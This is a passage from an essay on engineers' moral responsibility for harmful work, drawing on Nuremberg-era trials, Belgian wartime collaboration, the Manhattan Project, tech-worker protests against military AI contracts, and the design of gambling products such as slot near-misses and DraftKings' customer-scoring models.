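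The judges in the IG Farben case concluded from earlier decisions that an order or a law can excuse people only if it deprives them of a moral choice. It cannot excuse them if they were responsible for the order, went beyond what it required or acted on their own initiative. On the forced-labour charge, the tribunal convicted managers who had sought camp labour for a factory beside Auschwitz, and acquitted others who had used the workers the government assigned.

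We can apply the same test to people whom nobody threatened. An engineer who codes the payment screen as specified is to blame, but one who runs extra experiments to find which menu hides the date best has a much weaker claim to have been following orders. Prüfer and Sander both fail this test badly, because the most damning documents against them are suggestions they made.

The prison sentences are a poor guide to how much blame anyone deserved. No IG Farben manager received more than eight years, for crimes that killed thousands of workers. The American High Commissioner released Krupp in 1951 and returned his property. By then, the United States wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union.

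### The rule on superior orders

Under Article 8 of the charter for the main Nuremberg trial, an order from a government or a superior did not free anyone from responsibility, but the judges could reduce the punishment. The judges in that trial added that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", not whether an order existed. The IG Farben tribunal quoted this passage (reproduced by Mazal Library) and based its own rule on it.

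The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient on paper. Under Article 33, an order excuses a person only if they were legally obliged to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Duress is a separate defence under Article 31 and requires a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm.

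These rules cover only the gravest international crimes, so no one could be convicted under them for hiding a due date. But they show that an order by itself is a weak excuse, even for a soldier, who can be court-martialed for disobeying, whereas an engineer at a private company can usually resign.

### Producing for the occupier

Industrialists in occupied countries had a better argument than Krupp, because the occupier really had imposed itself on them and their own people stood to suffer. In Belgium, an informal group of bankers and industrialists under Alexandre Galopin, head of the country's largest holding company, agreed in 1940 to keep their factories working for Germany, refusing only to make weapons and ammunition in the strict sense. According to *Conflitti Militari e Popolazioni Civili*, a volume of conference papers on military history, Galopin's official reasons were that Belgium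 needed to pay for imported food and that the Germans would otherwise deport its workers, as they had in 1916. The volume describes these motives as at least partly sincere.

In *The Baron de Launoit*, Gillingham (1974) compared these reasons with what happened. Belgian companies produced about 65 billion francs' worth of goods for German buyers, more than the Belgian state spent in the same period. Almost no food came in return, and Belgians lived on what they grew. Mass deportations began in November 1942 anyway. Belgian negotiators repeatedly asked for guarantees that production would protect their workers, but the Germans kept replying that they had no authority to give any.

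Gillingham also doubts that the Germans simply forced Belgian companies to produce. The military government had fewer than a thousand officials and could not have run the economy itself. Its power weakened as the war turned against Germany, but Belgian deliveries grew from about 1.07 billion Reichsmarks in 1941 to 1.26 billion in 1943.

His argument about food is strong, but the one about deportations is less conclusive. He points out that production and deportations rose together until late 1943, and infers that production protected no one. But both rose because Germany needed more of everything, and nobody can say how many more workers the Germans would have taken from idle factories. Still, people who claim to be preventing something worse should check from time to time whether they are succeeding. Business leaders gave the same justification in 1940, 1942 and 1944, whatever the Germans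 were doing.

Galopin never had to answer for the policy in court, because Belgian collaborators murdered him in February 1944. In *The Belgian Economic Elite and the Punishment of Economic Collaboration*, Luyten describes how judges and prosecutors clashed with business leaders after the war, rejecting the idea that a private committee could decide for the nation what was acceptable to sell to the enemy.

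Ordinary Belgians were often more forgiving. According to *Prosecution, Society and Politics*, the public was angry mainly at employers who had worked only for the German army or mistreated their staff, and at small traders suspected of black-market dealing. Many workers had feared deportation and were glad of a job at home. Their view deserves some weight because the policy was meant to protect them, among others, but soldiers and civilians in the countries fighting Germany had no say in it.

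France punished some companies heavily and others hardly at all. After the liberation the authorities jailed the car maker Louis Renault, whose factories had made trucks for the German army. He died in October 1944, before any trial, and the government took over his company in January 1945. In 1946 a court in Lyon sentenced another truck maker, Marius Berliet, to two years in prison and confiscated his property, though his family regained the company in 1949. Peugeot had also supplied the Germans, but from 1943 it helped the resistance sabotage its own machines, and the family kept the business.

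Politics influenced these decisions, because many in the new government wanted to nationalise large companies anyway. But France could also hold companies to account without deciding who was to blame. Special committees could take back profits from trade with the Germans even when no court had convicted anyone. The lending company's borrowers might find that approach attractive.

### Obedience as support

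The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had fled Nazi Germany, reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann in 1961. In her lecture "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship" (1964), she argued that "obedience" is the wrong word for adults in politics. Unlike a child, an adult who is said to obey an organisation actually supports it, because its leaders could do nothing without the people who carry out their plans. She concluded that we should ask these people why they gave their support, not why they obeyed.

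Arendt gave a similar answer to defendants who described themselves as cogs. A court can ask why they became cogs or remained cogs. She was also suspicious of people who stayed in their posts to prevent something worse, since those who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. The Germans she admired had withdrawn from public life. Most of them had asked themselves, without any theory, whether they could live with themselves after doing certain things.

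Arendt's argument seems right about Topf, whose furnaces the SS could not design for itself, and about the 20 engineers at the lending company, but it is too sweeping as a description of everyone who complies. A prisoner who carries bricks for the guards is not supporting them in a way that deserves blame. Arendt accepted that complete powerlessness is a valid excuse. Her argument is most useful against people who had some power but claimed to have none.

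### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, joined the American atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using one. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their own attempt. His reason for joining no longer applied, so he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

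In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat recalled why his colleagues stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few feared for their careers. Most, he wrote, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's memory 40 years later, and some colleagues may have had doubts they kept from him.

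Richard Feynman, a young physicist who stayed at Los Alamos, later confirmed part of this account. He too had joined because of the German threat, but he said it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany surrendered. He thought this failure had been immoral.

Other scientists stayed and objected. In July 1945 about 70 of them in Chicago signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard that asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan before making the terms of surrender public and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

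Scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project because they honestly believed the bomb would end the war with fewer deaths had a justification, though historians still argue about whether they were right. Those who left the decision to others had only a weak excuse, because they knew more about the weapon than almost anyone deciding its use. Historians have found no sign that Rotblat's departure delayed the bomb. He also gave up less by leaving than others might have, because he had a university post to return to. He was unusual because he had a specific reason for taking part and left when it no longer applied.

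### Can these cases tell us anything about ordinary work?

The excuses themselves carry over with hardly any changes.

| The recruit's excuse | A wartime version |
|---|---|
| I built only a part | Weinbacher might have thought the use of the gas was Tesch's responsibility |
| I was paid | Prüfer had a contract with Topf |
| Someone else would have done it | The SS would have achieved its aims without Tesch |
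| I was told to | Schultze acted on Ludwig Topf's instructions |
| It is legal | Schultze respected the laws of his country |

The questions that decided the trials also apply to the lending company's engineers. Judges asked what each defendant knew, whether he could affect the outcome and whether he had done more than anyone required of him. A borrower could ask each engineer the same questions and get different answers from the designer, the maintainer and the objector.

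Much else is different:

- **The wrong.** The SS murdered about a million people at Auschwitz, and nobody could reasonably have thought this acceptable. The lending company takes $30 from people who will mostly recover. In a contested industry, there may be no wrong to help with at all.
- **Criminality.** The Nuremberg and Hamburg courts were applying the laws of war, and even in Germany murder had never stopped being a crime in the statute book. The payment screen is legal.
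- **Intent.** The SS wanted its victims dead. The lending company does want borrowers to pay late, but many companies whose products do harm would be glad to sell them without it.
- **The danger of refusing.** People living under the Nazis had reason to be afraid, even if the danger to a furnace engineer was smaller than Prüfer claimed. The recruit risks $20,000 a year.

Only some of these differences help the recruit. A smaller wrong deserves less blame, but someone who could refuse safely has less of an excuse.

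There are serious objections to such comparisons. Mentioning Auschwitz in an argument about payment screens makes the screens seem more horrific than they are. The comparison can also make people complacent, because almost any engineer looks innocent beside Prüfer. And it presumes that the work is wrong, which is often what's in dispute. Liu (2021), a business student who wrote about companies at Auschwitz, argues that the usual frameworks of business ethics are difficult to apply in such exceptional times. If so, lessons from those times may be equally difficult to apply to ours.

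*The Ovenbuilders of the Holocaust* (van Baar and Huisman, 2012), a study of corporate crime, found that ordinary explanations of company wrongdoing, such as internal competition and a gradual sense that the work is normal, fit Topf. It also found that the Nazi regime had a crucial influence on the company's motives and opportunities, and removed the controls that might have stopped it. In another country, the same rivalry between Topf's engineers would have led them to improve the company's brewing equipment.

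The usual reply is that extreme cases test principles. If being paid always excused people, it would have excused Prüfer. It didn't, so an engineer who offers a salary as an excuse has to say what else about their case supports it. This argument is sound, but it shows only that pay doesn't always excuse people, not that it never does. Having three children could not excuse Weinbacher, but the engineer with the mortgage may still have an excuse for a far smaller wrong.

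The wartime cases can also give us reason not to blame someone. If helping an organisation that does evil were always enough for guilt, the British should have hanged Drosihn, and perhaps the typists too. Most people would find that monstrous. That is a good reason to require both knowledge and a real contribution before blaming the staff of a lending company, who do far less harm.

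## Can engineers refuse, and does refusing work?

Joseph Rotblat could leave Los Alamos partly because he had a university post to return to. Many engineers have no such fallback, but there are less drastic ways to refuse than resigning.

Suppose one of the lending company's 20 engineers decides that the payment screen is wrong. The easiest response is to decline the task and ask to work on another part of the app. The next easiest is to ask for a transfer to another team. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pointed to this option in 2018 for employees who objected to military contracts that the company intended to keep. A transfer removes the engineer from all or most of the work. It also suits the managers, who can replace an objector with somebody willing.

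An engineer who objects inside the company loses some goodwill, and perhaps a promotion, but at least tries to change the design. Organising with colleagues is riskier, but it can turn a refusal that makes no difference into one that does. Suppose a team of 20 needs only 19 engineers to finish the software. One engineer who refuses alone saves the borrowers nothing. If two refuse together, the team is an engineer short, and if that delays the launch by a month, borrowers keep $250,000.

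An engineer who reports a harmful design to a regulator or a journalist may bring in someone with the power to stop it, but she risks a lawsuit or a ruined career. An engineer who resigns loses her salary. If she has a good offer elsewhere, that may be a smaller sacrifice than going to a regulator, but an engineer with a mortgage could lose her home.

### When leaving weakens the people who stay

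In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided the responses to a failing organisation into "exit", which means leaving, and "voice", which means complaining. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways kept losing freight to lorries but didn't improve. He argued that the customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, left first. The railways could tolerate the lost business because the state covered their losses, and hardly anyone was left to complain.

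The same thing can happen in a team of engineers. Suppose five of the 20 object to the hidden due dates, and the managers would back down if five objected but not if four did. If one of the five quietly takes another job, the other four fail. The engineer who left is no longer helping to cheat anyone, but the borrowers would have been better off if that engineer had stayed and objected.

The possibility of exit also gives voice much of its force, because managers can safely ignore people who will never leave. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private but kept their posts. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and discounted them. According to one former official, President Johnson would greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues could easily come to discount the objector at the lending company, who complains about the design and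 then codes it, in the same way.

Quitting does the most harm to remaining colleagues when an engineer leaves early and quietly, is easy to replace, and was one of the few willing to object. It does much less harm if objecting has already failed and the engineer says publicly why they are leaving.

### Wiener's letter

In 1946 a researcher at the aircraft maker Boeing asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of a paper that would help with guided missiles. Wiener had written it for the American government during the war. He refused, and *The Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". Wiener wrote that after Hiroshima, providing scientific information was not necessarily innocent. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home. He did not expect to publish any more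 work that militarists could misuse.

Wiener's refusal kept little from Boeing. He himself pointed out that the government owned the paper and could supply it, and his main wartime report was published as a book in 1949. His prediction was also too sweeping, since some guided missiles now defend cities by shooting down other missiles. The letter was more effective as a public argument than as a way to withhold information, and Wiener could make that argument fairly safely because he was a well-known professor at MIT.

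### What software engineers feel able to do

Widder, Zhen, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2023), in *It's About Power*, asked software engineers in less protected positions what worried them and what they did about it. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21, on five continents, including employees of non-profits, contractors and companies outside the technology industry. Their worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising.

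These engineers could identify ethical problems but often lacked the power to resolve them. Some could not afford to risk their jobs, and some worked for organisations that had strong incentives to carry on. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot problems isn't enough, and that they need help building collective power. People with ethical worries were probably more likely to volunteer for the study, so it can't show how common such worries are. The study also didn't test whether collective power works, but protests against military and state contracts at two large technology companies provide some evidence.

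| Protest | What staff asked for | Who joined | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | End military contracts | Nearly 200 signed a letter | No decisive action |
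| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | End a contract with the Israeli government | Staff held sit-ins at two offices, and Google dismissed about 50 people | The contract continued |
| Microsoft, 2024–25 | End contracts with the Israeli military | Organisers counted about 1,500 signatures | Microsoft cut off some services to one unit |
| Google, Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Over 600 signed a letter, rising to about 1,000 | Google signed the agreement |

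### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. Google won a contract in September 2017 and kept it quiet by working through another contractor. The Intercept (2018) reported that executives had played it down as a $9 million contract while expecting the work to grow to $250 million a year.

When employees found out, some organised through a group called the Maven Conscientious Objectors (Firstpost, *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*). Google replied that the software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only" (quoted in CRN, *Reports*). This did not calm the staff, and on 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her division that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" after the contract ended in March 2019 (Fortune, 2018).

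Days later Google published AI principles. As CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* describes, the company pledged not to build weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. This was less than the letter had asked for. Google finished the Maven contract and remained free to do other military work. One version of Google's *AI Principles* also warned that the list of excluded uses "may evolve".

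Maven carried on without Google, and the data company Palantir became one of its main contractors. The protest kept Google's engineers out of the project but didn't stop the Pentagon from using AI on drone footage. Later in 2018, Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles.

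Defenders of military work disagreed with the protesters' goal. Jeff Bezos, then head of Amazon, said the United States would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Microsoft's Smith argued that the country needs a strong defence, and that the people who understand a technology best should stay in the debate about how the military uses it.

These replies deserve more weight than any defense the lending company could offer. Most voters want armed forces of some kind, and better image analysis might spare civilians by making strikes more accurate, or kill more of them by making strikes easier to order. Google's engineers had little way of knowing which would happen, so their case against Maven was much less certain than a borrower's case against hidden due dates.

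Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. An engineer could reasonably find this persuasive, but anyone who had stayed at Google because of the pledge now knew that the company could withdraw it without their consent.

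### Contracts with Israel

In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Three years later TIME reported that staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had written a letter saying that sales to militaries broke Google's own AI rules. The staff wanted a review of military customers and a new governance body, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

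Other employees staged sit-ins in New York and California in April 2024. Google said the protesters had disrupted their colleagues' work, and that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. It dismissed employees over the sit-ins, including some who said they had not taken part.

Hossam Nasr worked on Microsoft's cloud service Azure and discovered that the Israeli military used it. He helped start a protest group, and in October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes him saying that Microsoft dismissed him by telephone the next day. The company said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

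In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The company investigated again, and in September it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry used, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its other Israeli contracts. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

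It is hard to say how much of this the protesters achieved. Microsoft acted after the newspaper's report, which drew on leaked documents and sources inside the company, so the people who gave information to journalists seem to have accomplished more than those who held a vigil. The protests may still have made the report harder to ignore. The journalists also had evidence that a customer was breaking one of Microsoft's existing rules, which is easier for a company to act on than a demand to drop a whole category of customers.

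### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged this in court. OpenAI and xAI accepted the terms. Google did the same in April, hours after its staff published their letter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

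Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's agreement with the Pentagon says its models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this doesn't bind the Pentagon, and one said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful use the government wanted. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. It could also point out that its competitors had agreed to similar terms, and that refusing might be legally and commercially dangerous.

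The protest was proportionally much smaller than the 2018 one. Nearly 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed the Maven letter. In 2026, a thousand signatures represented roughly half of 1 per cent of about 190,000 employees. Some staff had not heard of the agreement. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power, and that Google had closed internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, as Nolan reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026).

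### One researcher's attempt to stop it

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes from the inside an attempt to prevent the agreement. Alex Turner, one of hundreds of research scientists at DeepMind, decided early that Google would not care if 100 engineers like him resigned, but that it might care about losing a few stars who would be very hard to replace. He concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

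About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that the signatures on this brief added to some officials' doubts about Google, which they already distrusted for abandoning Maven. The 2018 protest was therefore still affecting how the Pentagon saw Google eight years later, after Google had given up the pledge that came out of it.

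Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page counter-proposal. It ruled out uses such as targeting without human control and allowed others, such as missile defence. A seven-member body, with two seats for the cloud business, would review contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. The company could overrule this body but would have to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, asked two senior policy staff to evaluate the proposal. Turner never received their assessment, and learned of the Pentagon agreement late one night from a group chat. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June.

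Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave, and guesses from the agreement's lack of binding limits that Dean never made the threat. This is plausible, but Turner wasn't present at the negotiations, and Google might have let Dean leave. Dean did leave that August, but did not publicly connect his departure with the agreement. Other people were still resigning over it in October.

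Hassabis has defended staying by saying that he wants a say when safety questions arise. Turner asks what this has achieved, since the agreement contained no binding concession to the staff who objected. This is good evidence that insiders failed in one important case, but it doesn't show that they always fail. Turner himself notes that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an ethics review. But he argues persuasively that an ethics review can stop a drone project because Google knows what the project is for, whereas under the new terms nobody will tell Google how the Pentagon uses a general-purpose model on a classified network.

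### The resignations that followed

Few people left at first. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported in June that a Google director was resigning over the contracts. Turner, who knew of nobody else who had left, identifies him as René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android phone security.

In October two DeepMind researchers resigned. Andreas Kirsch, who had publicly criticised the agreement in April, told the BBC that Google's oversight of military uses was neither meaningful nor sufficient. Sofia Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and left on 20 October. Liguori objected to what Google was already selling, whereas other AI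 researchers had quit for fear that AI might turn against humanity. She wrote to her colleagues, urging them to "stay human" and saying she no longer believed the technology would do more good than harm.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that the BBC knew of other staff who had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Google told the BBC that it checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns. Google did not offer to change the agreement. By then the Pentagon had similar arrangements with seven other companies.

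Hirschman's worry applies here, because DeepMind has lost some of the people most willing to object, just as their colleagues were trying to build a union. But Kirsch and Turner had both tried objecting before leaving, and all three explained their reasons in public. Leaving silently in April for better-paid jobs at a competitor would have been worse for the colleagues who stayed.

### Reporting a danger and refusing lawful work

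The law gives these engineers much better protection for reporting some dangers than for refusing lawful work. Most American employees work "at will", which means an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. California bars employers from punishing workers for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, or for refusing to take part in one. The lending company's design is legal where it operates, so an engineer there who refused to code it could be fired.

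California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds protection for employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a breach of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". Roughly, a catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

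Most engineers at these companies do other work, so these provisions don't cover them. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so the act would probably not help someone who objected to the Pentagon's lawful use of Google's models, even a member of a safety team. The act protects people who report a danger but doesn't give anyone a right to stop working on it.

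Courts have occasionally considered whether employees have a right to refuse work they believe is unethical. Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at the drug company Ortho, opposed the development of a medicine for children that contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In 1980 New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against her. It accepted that a professional code might sometimes protect an employee who refuses to do something, but only if the code clearly forbids the act, and it found that a disagreement over whether the research was ethical did not meet that standard.

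Eddie Thomas did better with a religious objection. Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked at an Indiana foundry that moved him to a department making tank turrets. He quit, and the state refused him unemployment benefit. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that he was entitled to the benefit, though he did not get his old job back. Thomas had admitted that he would make steel that might end up in weapons, but the Court said it was not for judges to call the line he drew unreasonable.

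British whistleblowing law protects people who disclose wrongdoing or danger. British equality law covers some serious philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, which might help a committed pacifist but would be less useful to an engineer who accepts most military work and objects to one project. Employers could write a right to refuse particular projects into engineers' contracts, and a union could bargain for it.

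### Is there a duty to refuse in vain?

Suppose an engineer at the lending company expects the managers to ignore every objection, replace anyone who leaves and launch on time. Refusing would not save the borrowers any money, but the engineer would still have a duty not to help cheat them.

The philosopher Thomas Hill argued in *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence* (1979) that denouncing a wrong can be worthwhile even when it will do no good, because people can reasonably want to dissociate themselves from it. Critics may fairly call this self-indulgent if other people suffer as a result, as when the fifth objector leaves and the remaining four can no longer save the borrowers. That fifth objector may do better to stay and keep objecting for a while, preferably without writing the code.

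Refusing is also rarely certain to fail, and some refusals require almost no sacrifice. Suppose a one-hour meeting with the managers has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the date moved back to the front page. That chance is still worth $3,000 to the borrowers in the first year, so nearly everyone on the team owes them at least the meeting.

A public promise can create a duty even if keeping it wouldn't prevent harm. Turner argues that the executives who signed the 2018 pledge should explain how staying at Google is consistent with it, say they have changed their minds, or leave. The signatories might reply that selling a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting autonomous weapons. That may be defensible, but they should make the argument openly, since other people relied on their word.

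Engineers who made no such promise rarely have a general duty to resign over military work, because informed people disagree about whether it is wrong. An engineer who thinks a democracy needs good weapons but fears mass surveillance can try to avoid working on surveillance. How directly an engineer's work contributes to the military use also matters. An engineer who improves the routing of electricity contributes very little to what the Pentagon does, while one who removes a safety filter at the government's request contributes a lot. The hardest case is an engineer who improves the general model and can't find out what its classified users do with it. That engineer should at least press for limits the company can enforce, and has a much stronger reason to leave if management refuses even to discuss them.

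Financial need may excuse the engineer with the mortgage for writing the code while she looks for another job, but it would not excuse her for keeping quiet when she could safely have objected or asked for other work.

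## What are engineers answerable for in the gambling industry?

The lending company's engineers were fairly easy to judge because borrowers never agreed to have their due dates hidden. People who bet on a football match have agreed to risk their money, and many enjoy it. An engineer at a gambling company can therefore argue that the customers chose to bet, a defence the recruit did not have.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought people should be free to gamble, but he could not decide whether they should be free to keep a gambling house. The keeper profits from other people's excess, yet it seemed odd to Mill to punish the accessory when the principal, the gambler, must go free. The same difficulty applies to engineers. If someone who loses $500 on a match has wronged nobody, the engineer who wrote the betting app has not helped that person do wrong. Critics therefore have to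 identify a wrong that the company does to its customers.

### What gambling engineers build

Casino games depend on a calculation. A customer's expected loss is

stake × house edge × number of bets

where the house edge is the share of each bet that the company keeps on average. Someone who plays an online slot machine at $1 a spin, with an edge of 8 per cent and a spin every six seconds, can expect to lose $48 an hour. If an engineer shortens each spin to four seconds, the expected loss rises to $72 an hour, although the odds on each spin are the same.

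Designers also decide what losing looks like. A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as a jackpot symbol stopping just above the line. In 1984 the engineer Inge Telnaes patented a way for a computer to choose each result from a long "virtual reel" and then stop a shorter physical reel in the matching place. Suppose the physical reel has 22 positions, one of them a jackpot, and the virtual reel has 64. If one virtual position leads to the jackpot and ten lead to the spaces on either side of it, the jackpot symbol lands on the line about once in 64 spins and just above or below it about once in six. A player judging by the physical reel would expect a jackpot once in 22 spins and a near miss once in 11.

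Psychologists disagree about whether near misses keep people playing. In a 2009 experiment by Luke Clark and colleagues, people found near misses unpleasant but were keener to continue after them if they had picked the winning symbol themselves. A 2020 review by Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues found little good evidence that near misses prolong play. Either way, the reel in this example misleads players about their odds.

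Other engineers build betting apps, which now take bets on the next point in a tennis match. Data scientists score customers to decide who should get a free bet, and sometimes build models to detect signs of addiction.

### What slot-machine designers said about their work

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years interviewing gamblers and machine designers in Las Vegas for *Addiction by Design* (2012). Heavy players told her that they played mainly to stay in "the machine zone", a kind of trance in which they stopped worrying about money, work and family, rather than to win. Designers also wanted to keep them playing, which the industry measured as "time on device".

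The designers seldom thought of their work as causing addiction. The manager for responsible gambling at IGT, a leading manufacturer, told Schüll that the company's designers were thinking about how to beat Bally, a competitor, and how to make the machines that earned the most. Designers also said they were giving players what they wanted. That was partly true, since players did want the zone, but only the players were paying for it.

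These designers were probably sincere. But anyone who measures how long people stay at a machine, and works to increase that time, has good reason to ask what happens to those who stay longest. A designer in that position who doesn't think about addiction is negligent.

### How many people does gambling harm?

Americans bet nearly $167 billion on sports in 2025 and lost nearly $17 billion of it, according to the Taiwanese journalist 方 (2026) in *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*. At that loss rate of about 10 per cent, someone who bets $20 a week loses roughly $104 a year, which most people can afford to spend on a hobby.

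Estimates of how many people have a serious gambling problem depend heavily on the survey. In Great Britain, the Gambling Commission's 2024 survey put the figure at 2.7 per cent of adults, while earlier health surveys in England had found less than 0.5 per cent. The difference is more than a million people. Gamblers may be more likely than other people to answer a survey about gambling, which would make the newer figure too high. They may also be less honest with an interviewer, which would make the older one too low. In the United States, the National Council on Problem Gambling estimates that about 2.5 million adults, or 1 per cent, have a severe problem in a given year, and another 5 to 8 million have a milder one.

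These averages include people who never gamble or only buy lottery tickets. A 2024 review in *The Lancet Public Health* estimated that gambling was a problem for 8.9 per cent of people who bet on sports and 15.8 per cent of those who used online casinos or slots. The last figure is more relevant than the national one to an engineer who builds an online casino.

The share of the industry's revenue that comes from people with gambling problems is harder to establish. Australia's Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that they accounted for about 40 per cent of spending on gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22 to 60 per cent. In Britain, a House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60 per cent of the industry's profits came from the 5 per cent of gamblers who had a problem or were at risk of one. The second figure covers a broader group, so the two aren't comparable, and such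 estimates often rely on people's memories of what they spent. Companies have much better records. Tupikova (2026) reports in *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors* that when three members of Congress asked DraftKings about its most valued customers, the company did not disclose its loss and revenue figures.

### Two models at DraftKings

DraftKings is one of the two largest sports-betting companies in the United States and runs online casinos. On 19 September 2026, *The New York Times* published an investigation of how DraftKings used customer data, based on internal documents and interviews with about 40 former employees. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes the main findings.

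Jayden Butts, a former data analyst, described a machine-learning model that he had the job of testing on real casino customers. Data scientists had trained it on past records. Each week it used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that the company called "elasticity". Customers with below-average scores received fewer incentives. Butts summed up the question as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If so, he said, the company would "open the floodgates". Tupikova (2026), in *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses*, dates the model to 2023 and says it ranked players by how much they would lose per promotion.

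Two other former employees said they had warned that this kind of targeting could exploit problem gamblers. They said they were told not to add any protections.

Jake Shannin worked on a model to predict which customers might develop a gambling problem. He said the team had found it was "possible even with simple rules to get a better-than-guessing sense" of who would need an intervention. In early 2025 the team was ready to present the model to DraftKings officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer. The company cancelled the meeting on the day it was to take place. Two former employees said DraftKings had also shelved two other attempts to build something similar.

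Kalani told the *Times* that the company's leaders made a "collective decision" against predicting problem gambling because they judged that the technology "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was a "better methodology". She also said the promotion tools were no different from other companies' marketing. DraftKings has since told Congress that it does not target people who are likely to lose, and described safeguards and limits on its use of AI (Mitic, 2026, *DraftKings Rejects VIP Targeting Claims in Congress Reply*).

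Kalani's reply about the harm model could be right. Neither she nor Shannin gave an error rate, so outsiders can't tell which method is better. Predicting a fairly rare problem also produces many false alarms. Suppose 3,000 of a company's 100,000 customers have a gambling problem, and a model identifies 1,800 of them but also flags a tenth of everyone else. It would flag 11,500 people, of whom only about 16 per cent have a problem, so closing every flagged account would be absurd.

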